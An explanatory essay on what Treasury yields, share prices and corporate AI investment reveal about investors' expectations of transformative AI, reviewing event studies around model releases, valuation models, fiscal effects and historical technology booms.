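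A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Andrews and Farboodi tested bonds of many maturities, and one could look unusual by chance, so they corrected the p-values for the number of bonds.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
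| All | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| General AI now expected sooner | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| General AI now expected sooner | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| General AI now expected later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| General AI now expected later | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only the permutation test with the short window gives a p-value below 0.05. Doubling that p-value to allow for the choice between two windows raises it from 0.039 to 0.078. The evidence that releases in general lower yields is therefore suggestive at best.

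### Good and bad news about AI

An impressive model should affect yields differently from a disappointing one. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi used the Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

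Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that brought general AI nearer. The evidence for a fall is stronger for these releases than for all releases together. The permutation p-value is 0.007, and multiplying it by four to correct for testing two windows and two groups still gives only about 0.03.

The more the expected date moved nearer, the more yields on ten-year and twenty-year bonds tended to fall over the short window, with a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. Over the long window, the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.441).

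If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these were mildly good news by a different measure, the Metaculus probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. This probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. But it was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so the explanation relies on a few early releases.

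The fall in yields around the 17 releases holds up under several checks. Leaving out any single date hardly changes its size. That includes the release of GPT-4, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when fear of a banking crisis was pushing yields down. The fall does lose statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of dates are left out. At long maturities, it remains significant after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also looks unusual when compared with yield changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions instead of random days.

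### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the 2025 version of the study to 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, and the overall result was different. Of these models, 23 were open-weight, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, modify and run. The other 24 were closed, so customers could use them only through services the developer controlled.

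In the 15 trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower, relative to its trend, than at the start of the window. After an open release it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. The p-values are 0.01 or less for the fall, 0.04 to 0.08 for the rise, and below 0.01 for the difference between them. TIPS yields moved in the same directions, but less. The effect across all releases combined was close to zero.

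Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and many are Chinese, but neither fact seems to explain the contrast. Björkegren found no clear difference in yields by a model's test scores, its distance from the best model available, or, for open models, the developer's country. He also found no clear difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date nearer and releases that pushed it back. This seems to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, although mixing open and closed models could hide such a difference.

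If bond yields do respond differently to open and closed models, the reason may be who gains from them. The profits from a closed model go largely to its owner, while any firm can build on an open one and may borrow to do so, which would raise interest rates. Björkegren offers this as one of several possible explanations. Others are that open advances raise expected growth or the risk of extinction more than closed ones do.

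But the rise in yields around open releases may not be a separate finding from the fall around closed ones. The 47 windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, and the period contains only about 700, so the windows overlap. Yields rose over the whole period, so if they fell around closed releases, they must have risen on other days, and many of those days were near an open release.

The ten-year yield, for example, rose by almost a percentage point between August and October 2023, when Alibaba and Mistral released open models and none of the four leading companies released a closed one. It then fell by about a point in November and December, when investors began to expect interest rate cuts and three closed models came out. Björkegren finds that no particular release drives the contrast between open and closed releases, but that the contrast loses statistical significance in some smaller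 samples.

### What 30 overlapping events can show

Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows overlap even more than Björkegren's. Their lengths add up to 1,830 trading days, but the period has only about 800, enough for about 13 windows without overlap. Windows around random dates overlap too, so the permutation test accounts for some of this. But few days are far from every release, which makes it hard to estimate how yields would have moved without AI news.

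Shorter windows would include less unrelated news. Three economists who dispute the study's original interpretation report that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around the 17 releases in the study's 2025 version. If yields typically move by 6 basis points a day, chance alone would typically produce an average move of only about 2.5 basis points in either direction. The three-day fall is better evidence of a link with the releases than a fall over six or twelve weeks, but the economists give no p-value for it, and a short window misses any reaction to what investors learned in advance.

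The strength of the result also depends on which companies' releases are counted. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek, bringing the total to 44 dates, yields still fell around the releases that brought general AI nearer, but the result was less statistically significant. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate also fell around model releases, but they add little independent evidence because they come from the same bond market in the same few years.

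Yields probably fall around impressive releases of closed models, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. Releases since December 2025 will provide a fairer test, because researchers can now choose the companies, windows and forecasts before looking at the yields.

### Lower growth or less chance of an extreme outcome

The study's interpretation has changed since its first version, which circulated in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). The 2025 working paper by Andrews and Farboodi concentrated on releases in 2023 and 2024 and interpreted the fall with a simple model of a single household. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* presented the results as a possible sign that investors don't expect AI to raise American living standards broadly. (The article refers to falling bond prices, but yields fell, so prices rose.)

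The 2026 version adds the releases of 2025, leaves DeepSeek out of the main list and uses a regression like Björkegren's to deal with the overlaps. Andrews and Farboodi now treat the simple model as one of several possible explanations. They still conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because otherwise a release should not move the yields of bonds unconnected to AI.

The simple model uses the Ramsey rule in reverse, to infer investors' expectations from interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi used TIPS to calculate the interest rates that investors expect more than ten years ahead, when AI might have changed growth. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. At σ = 0.5, this means that investors expect annual growth to be 0.049 points lower. Alternatively, it could mean that they think the annual chance of an extreme outcome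 is 0.098 points lower, where the outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

Greater uncertainty could also lower rates, but in this model it would lower them more at longer horizons. Rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty explains little of the fall.

A lower chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make nominal Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. But at long maturities, nominal bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

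Taken literally, the estimates are implausible. Over 30 releases, they add up to a 1.47-percentage-point fall in annual consumption growth, which might normally be about 1.8%, or alternatively to a 2.93-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both totals count some days' falls in yields more than once, because this calculation averages changes over overlapping windows. Even so, the 30-year real rate rose by more than a point between the end of 2022 and March 2026, so other news would have had to push rates up a great deal to outweigh the releases.

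### Gains for people who save

Good news about AI could also lower yields if the gains are unequal, as in Maresca's second model, where people who fear being left behind buy safe bonds. The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed a more optimistic mechanism, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise. AI makes people who are already rich richer, and rich people save a larger share of what they receive. Their extra saving lowers interest rates, which supports high share prices and investment in AI.

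Suppose AI news leads people to expect $1 trillion a year of extra income. Saving rises by $50 billion a year if the income goes to households that save 5% of it, and by $400 billion if it goes to households that save 40%. Expected growth is the same in both cases, but interest rates would be lower in the second.

This can explain the fall around releases only if the news makes shareholders richer at the same time. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 index or the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI. That is evidence against Caballero's explanation and, to a lesser extent, Maresca's, but it doesn't rule either out. Share prices are so volatile that a small gain is hard to detect, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the period.

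### Whether AI makes government debt safer

These interpretations all treat American government bonds as completely safe. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that they aren't, because their value falls on bad news about the budget and investors now pay a smaller premium for their safety. Lustig, Kung and Paron apply this idea to AI in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If AI raises growth, the government can repay its debts more easily, so investors will accept a lower yield.

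Tax revenue grows with the economy, while much government spending depends on the number of pensioners or on yearly decisions by Congress. Suppose GDP is $30 trillion, grows by 4% a year in dollar terms, and the government collects 17.5% of it in tax. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year adds a total of about $2.2 trillion to GDP over ten years and $380 billion to revenue. Lustig, Kung and Paron cite an official rule of thumb by which spending on programmes such as Social Security rises by only $43 billion. Deficits therefore shrink by about $340 billion, plus some savings on interest.

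This is close to their $388 billion figure for the change in the deficit. But they also say revenue would change by $572 billion, and subtracting $43 billion from that gives a deficit change of $529 billion. The larger deficit figure requires revenue to change by about 1.5% when GDP changes by 1%. They use both 1.07 and 1.53 for this ratio in their post, and only 1.07 fits the $388 billion.

They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4% of its $32.1 trillion market value. If a one-point fall in yields raises the price of the average bond by about 6%, yields would have to fall by about 0.7 points to produce the same gain. The post gives 0.7 points in one place and 1.01 points in another. The $1.3 trillion estimate assumes that faster growth raises interest rates, and without that assumption the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

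The estimate depends heavily on the distant future. The official forecast is for large government deficits over the next 30 years, so all of the debt's present value comes from surpluses after 2055. Lustig and his co-authors choose a value for these surpluses that matches today's bond prices, rather than predicting them. This assumes that some future government will correct the budget.

Congress could also use up the gains, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s when it cut taxes in 2001 and 2003. The Yale Budget Lab also warns that AI could reduce revenue by shifting income from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly (Fortune, 2026).

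Faster growth may help the budget even under unfavourable conditions. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) modelled several combinations of faster growth, job losses and inequality. In the most severe scenario, AI permanently displaces workers and nearly all the gains go to the owners of capital. According to Columbia Gorge News, federal debt in that scenario reaches about 126% of GDP, compared with 175% by 2056 in the official forecast.

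The debt explanation is plausible in principle, but other prices give it little support. If model releases made the government less likely to default, the cost of insuring its bonds against default should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in that cost for five-year bonds, although five-year yields fell. Corporate bond yields also fell around the 17 releases that brought general AI nearer. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened, but it didn't. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI could have made companies safer at the same time.

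### Why the direction doesn't reveal the expected pace of AI

Borrowing for AI investment pushes bond yields up. The Dallas Fed (2026) cites estimates that AI-related companies with good credit ratings would issue about $300 billion of bonds in 2026. After adjusting for the bonds' maturities, this could add about an eighth as much to the supply of long-term debt as the Treasury does. A model release could therefore lower yields while the investment it encourages raises them.

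The same fall in yields can also fit opposite beliefs about growth. In the simple model, a fall of about 10 basis points means investors expect annual growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower. In the government-debt calculation, where 0.1 points of extra growth lowers yields by about 70 basis points, the same fall means they expect growth to be about 0.014 points higher. Over 30 releases, these increases would add up to roughly 0.4 points, close to Cowen's forecast of half a point, although overlapping windows make this total too high as well.

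Yields could change little even if investors expected very rapid growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI raises expected long-term growth to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the growth is so risky. With modest extra demand for safe assets from worried workers or wealthy savers, the rate would fall instead.

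## What share prices can and cannot say

AI's effect on bond yields is hard to detect, but its effect on share prices seems obvious. The chipmaker Nvidia's value reached $5 trillion in late October 2025, or about 17% of American GDP (Cowen 2025). But high prices for AI shares don't necessarily mean that investors expect the economy to grow quickly, and investors who do expect rapid growth may not pay more for shares in general.

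### Current valuations

American shares as a whole are expensive. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, stood at 94 times its yearly dividends, according to Wachter and Wachter. An undated article in the magazine Worth puts the index at about 23 times expected earnings, a ratio 40% above its 20-year average. The article also puts the total value of American shares at well over 200% of GDP, compared with about 150% at the peak of the internet boom.

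The Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by average earnings over the previous ten years, has been higher only once in the past century, just before the internet crash. The investment firm AQR places the ratio at the 96th percentile of its history, according to *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year* (Dubach, 2026).

Investors may be paying even more than these ratios suggest. In Haver Analytics' *Never Have Investors Paid So Much for So Little Corporate Output* (2026), David Levy points out that earnings are unusually high relative to sales. If investors pay 40% more than usual for each dollar of profit, and companies make 30% more profit than usual on each dollar of sales, then investors pay 82% more than usual for each dollar of sales.

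A few companies account for much of the S&P 500's value. The newsletter *The Number Is Going Up* estimates that the ten largest made up 38–41% of the index in January 2026, compared with 25–27% in 2000. On one day in October 2025, the index reached a record even though nearly 80% of its stocks fell.

Some of the most important AI companies aren't in the index. *The 2026 Stock Market Bubble*, another newsletter, gives OpenAI's value as $840 billion. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would be 20 times the highest reported figure for its annualised revenue.

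### Why faster growth may not raise share prices

If dividends grow at a steady rate *g* and investors discount them at a rate *r*, the price of a share divided by next year's dividend is

*P*/*D* = 1/(*r* − *g*)

At a discount rate of 6% and dividend growth of 2%, a share that pays $1 next year is worth $25. If dividend growth rose to 4% and nothing else changed, the share would be worth $50. But faster growth in the whole economy also raises the discount rate under the Ramsey rule, *r* = ρ + *g*/σ. The table shows the combined effect when ρ is 1%.

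| σ | Growth | Discount rate | Price divided by dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 9% | 20 |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 100 |
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 100 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.5% | 200 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.75% | 400 |

At σ = 1 the two effects cancel, so the ratio of share prices to dividends is the same whether investors expect stagnation or explosive growth. At σ = 0.5, expecting to be richer makes people value future income so much less that share prices fall relative to dividends.

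Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often set σ below 1, which implies that growth lowers share prices, while economists who study asset prices typically set it above 1, which implies that growth raises them. (One sentence in the 2023 draft reverses this relationship, but its example, a study that puts σ at 0.1, correctly has share prices falling.) The draft's evidence from growth forecasts implies a σ of nearly 2, so share prices should rise with growth.

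The size of the rise is just as uncertain. The ratio doubles in the last two rows only because the discount rate is so close to the growth rate. If investors want an extra 5 percentage points of return for the risk of holding shares, the same increase in growth raises the ratio only from about 18 to 19.

All this applies to the market as a whole, whose dividends grow roughly in line with the economy. A single company's dividends can grow much faster without affecting interest rates, so good news about AI can raise the price of AI shares whatever the value of σ. But the company may be taking profits from other companies. If investors want a return of 8% and expect growth of 2%, a company worth $5 trillion has to pay its shareholders about $300 billion a year. That is 1% of American GDP, and the company could pay it without the economy growing faster.

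### Catastrophe and the division of the gains

Hopes and fears about AI also push share prices in opposite directions. Suppose that σ is 2 and that AI progress raises expected growth from 1% to 1.5%, but also adds a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction. ρ rises to 1.25% and the discount rate to 2%, so the ratio stays at 200 instead of doubling. The interest rate, however, rises from 1.5% to 2%. Chow and colleagues consider interest rates a better indicator than share prices because growth and extinction risk both push rates up.

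Even if AI is safe, its developers may not keep much of its value. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations to society between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers as lower prices.

This makes it very hard to infer AI's economic effect from AI companies' share prices. Suppose investors value all future profits from AI at $10 trillion. If AI companies keep 2.2% of the benefits, AI is worth about $450 trillion to society, or nearly four years of world output. If they keep half, it is worth $20 trillion, or about two months of world output.

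AI companies might keep more of the value they create than earlier innovators did, because few competitors can afford to train the best models. But they might keep less if a sufficiently capable AI helped Nvidia's rivals design equally good chips, or if competition between similar models pushed prices down to the cost of running them. Chow and colleagues add that a government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI. In 2023 they could also point to OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, which the company has since removed.

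The companies that gain most may not be listed on the stock market, or may not exist yet. Someone who foresaw in 1900 that cars would transform the economy would still have had to guess which of many small manufacturers would survive.

### Inferring growth from what companies invest

Wachter and Wachter start from companies' investment rather than their share prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. Forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They assume that the companies will at least break even on this spending, and calculate how much more productive AI must become for that to happen.

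The calculation treats the 2022 figure of $155 billion as the cost of maintaining existing equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the total stock is worth $620 billion. Suppose AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, so that the companies want 2.7 times as much equipment, or about $1,670 billion. Reaching that level takes about $1,200 billion in the first year, and maintaining it takes about $417 billion in each of the next three. The total is about $2,450 billion, which matches actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027.

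Citing industry forecasts, Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and a 50% chance in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even with no further jump, AI adds about three quarters of a percentage point a year to growth, more than Cowen expects. But the larger gains depend on the 50% chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty, not because they had evidence for that number.

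Wachter and Wachter derive their estimate of long-run growth, about 7% a year, from share prices. Dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price in May 2026. They assume that investors require a real return of about 8%: 2.7% on inflation-protected bonds plus roughly 5 points for the risk of shares. Dividends divided by price equal the required return minus the growth rate of dividends, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year. In their model, the AI sector grows that fast only if there is a 4% chance of another jump every year after 2030. The whole economy approaches the same rate only as AI comes to dominate it.

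The risk around this average is large. In the mildest scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, but the middle 80% of simulations range from 5% to 58%. In the most extreme scenario, the average is 231%, and the middle 80% range from 58% to 440%.

The 7% figure seems much less reliable than the estimate based on investment. If investors require only 3 percentage points of extra return for the risk of holding shares, implied growth falls to 4.6%. If companies also return 1.5% of their market value each year by buying back shares, it falls to about 3%. The method would also have failed badly in early 2000, when dividends were slightly over 1% of share prices and long-term real yields were about 4%. It would have implied growth of about 8% a year, but American output grew by less than 2% a year over the following decade.

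In the paper's own model of interest rates, σ is 1 and the value of all future consumption is 49.5 times this year's consumption in every scenario, including the one without AI. Growth doesn't affect the ratio in that model, so we can't infer expected growth from a high ratio. Wachter and Wachter avoid this problem in the earlier calculation by assuming that global investors supply money at a fixed rate of return. That assumption is reasonable for a boom in one small country, but not for a technology that would raise growth everywhere.

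### If the companies are mistaken

Spending shows what managers believe, but they could be wrong. If customers don't want much more AI at a profitable price, the companies will have wasted much of the money. Wachter and Wachter say the build-up would then be the largest misallocation of capital in history. They expect that share prices would fall, some companies might fail to repay their debts, and lower investment would reduce GDP.

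The companies may also overspend because they are racing one another. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve half the market, they will build two and a half times what the market needs, even if they all judge total demand correctly. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Even then, Amazon needed a twofold productivity gain to justify its spending, and Oracle needed a sixfold gain. Racing therefore probably doesn't explain all the spending, but the test can't show that the managers are right about the technology.

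The result also depends heavily on the estimate for 2027, which makes up 44% of the total, and none of the companies has issued a forecast for that year. Using only 2024 to 2026 lowers the required productivity gain from 2.7-fold to about twofold.

### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) offers a less optimistic reason for high AI share prices. Investors may buy the shares as insurance against AI taking their livelihoods. In the paper's model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50%, but the typical household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends rise 3.2-fold on AI shares but only 1.2-fold on other shares.

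At the level of risk aversion in the model, a household that has become a quarter poorer values an extra dollar about three times as much as before. Households will therefore pay a high price for shares that do well in that situation.

| Yearly chance of the advance | AI shares, price divided by dividend | Other shares, price divided by dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
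| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

A 1% yearly chance of such an advance is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. If one in five such advances causes extinction, the price of AI shares falls to 20.5 times dividends, because shares can't insure households against extinction. Even without that risk, the shares are only partial insurance, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry privately. If households could buy those stakes too, they could protect themselves fully and most of the extra price would disappear.

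Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, says in the preface that AI generated the rest of the paper. He wrote an outline and a set of tests, let AI agents revise the paper repeatedly, and corrected a few errors by hand. He also warns that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, holds only if extinction risk is left out. The result about share prices doesn't depend on that proposition.

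The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. According to the paper, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth explains some of this. The people most likely to lose their livelihoods also tend to own few shares, so their fears may have little influence on prices.

Wachter and Wachter's model makes the opposite prediction about risk. In that model, AI booms make everyone richer, so shares do best when people need money least, and investors demand an extra return of about 3 percentage points to hold them. The extra return is even larger in Maresca's model. Economists therefore disagree about whether AI makes shares riskier or AI shares protect against risk. The answer depends on whether the typical investor gains or loses from AI, which share prices alone can't show.

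### What earlier booms delivered

Investors have been right about an important technology and still lost most of their money.

| Boom | Rise in share prices | Later fall |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | about twofold, 1843–1845 | about two thirds by 1850 |
| American shares in the 1920s (Dow Jones index) | about sixfold, 1921–1929 | 89% by 1932 |
| Internet shares (Nasdaq index) | about fivefold, 1995–2000 | 78% by 2002 |

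British railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income in 1847, and the network grew from roughly 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850. Shareholders lost heavily in the crash, partly because many new lines attracted too little traffic. Yet Crafts estimates that steam contributed most to productivity after the crash, between 1850 and 1870, mainly through railways.

In the 1920s the benefits of electrification came during the boom, as factories reorganised around electric motors. This took little extra capital, so share prices rose far more than investment in factories. The Dow did not regain its 1929 peak until 1954, although much of the fall was due to the Depression rather than disappointment with electricity.

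Investment in telecommunications reached about 1.5% of American GDP in the late 1990s. In the crash that followed, the S&P 500 lost almost half its value, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *What Will End The AI Bull Market?*. Productivity kept growing quickly until 2004. According to Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the internet's reach and use have in many ways exceeded even optimistic projections, but many of the period's favourite companies did not last. Cisco, then the leading maker of internet equipment, survived and tripled its revenue, but its shares did not pass their 2000 peak until December 2025.

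Wachter and Wachter put AI investment at 2.4% of American GDP in 2026, higher than the telecommunications boom but well below Britain's railway boom. They think American railways are the closest parallel. The American network grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and companies abandoned 63% of it, mostly decades later when cars and lorries took over. Output per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, which is only 1.7% a year, so an investment boom on this scale is compatible with the slow change Cowen expects.

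Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) how share prices could rise and then fall even if investors are rational. While a technology is confined to a small industry, its failure would have little effect on most people's incomes, so investors discount its profits at a fairly low rate. If it succeeds and spreads, everyone's income depends on it. Investors then demand a higher return for the risk, which lowers the price.

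For example, suppose investors discount a new industry's dividends at 7%, and good news raises the dividends' expected growth from 2% to 5%. The price-to-dividend ratio rises from 20 to 50. If the technology then spreads through the economy and the discount rate rises to 9%, the ratio falls to 25. The price has halved although nobody has learned anything bad about the technology. Such a boom looks like a bubble only in hindsight, because investors could not have known beforehand that the technology would spread.

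This can't fully explain the British railway crash, since many companies' profits were lower than investors expected. But it means that a crash in AI shares would not show that AI had failed or that takeoff would be slow.

High share prices can also affect growth directly by making it cheaper for companies to invest. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) argues that an optimistic valuation can leave the economy with permanently more capital, even if the valuation later falls. This argument fits railway tracks better than AI chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years. The buildings and power connections of data centres should last much longer.

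Observers disagree about whether AI shares are in a bubble. The investment firm GMO (2026) says they are, although it wrote in January that the usual signs of a peak, such as a collapse in the most speculative shares, had not yet appeared. Cowen (2025), in *Is AI a Bubble?*, says it is too early to call it a bubble.

### Cowen's reading and the replies

In his 2024 interview with Patel, Cowen said interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", and concluded that investors did not expect very rapid growth. He repeated this conclusion in his February 2025 essay, adding that traders know about AI and AGI. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a summary of an interview that July, he accepted that Nvidia's market value, then $4 trillion, reflected enthusiasm about AI. But he thought other companies would also trade at unusual prices if investors expected AI to transform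 the whole economy soon.

One reply is that the rest of the market no longer looks normally priced. Suppose the S&P 500 trades at 23 times expected earnings and its ten largest companies make up 40% of its value. For the other 490 to trade at the index's 20-year average of about 16, the top ten would have to trade at nearly 60 times expected earnings, far more than companies of that size usually do. If the top ten trade at 30 times earnings, the others trade at about 20. Levy goes further, arguing that current prices require a dramatic and lasting acceleration in American growth.

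High prices don't prove that investors expect such an acceleration, though. Investors may instead be accepting lower returns than they used to, or expecting companies to keep a larger share of national income. So Cowen could be right that prices don't reflect an expected transformation, even if they are unusually high.

The more damaging reply is that ordinary prices are poor evidence against rapid growth. At σ = 1, the ratio of prices to dividends would be the same even if everyone expected explosive growth. AI could also hurt many existing companies while raising total output. In early February 2026, for example, shares in software companies fell because investors feared that AI would replace those companies' products. If investors expect some companies to gain and others to lose, the average company outside the AI industry could trade at an ordinary price even though investors expect AI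 to transform the economy.

Cowen's argument works best against the forecast that AI will soon raise profits in most industries and that existing shareholders will keep the gains. Investors who believed this would probably pay much more for shares in banks, retailers and manufacturers than they do now. They would not have this reason to pay more if they expected new companies to replace the old ones, or competition to pass the gains to customers.
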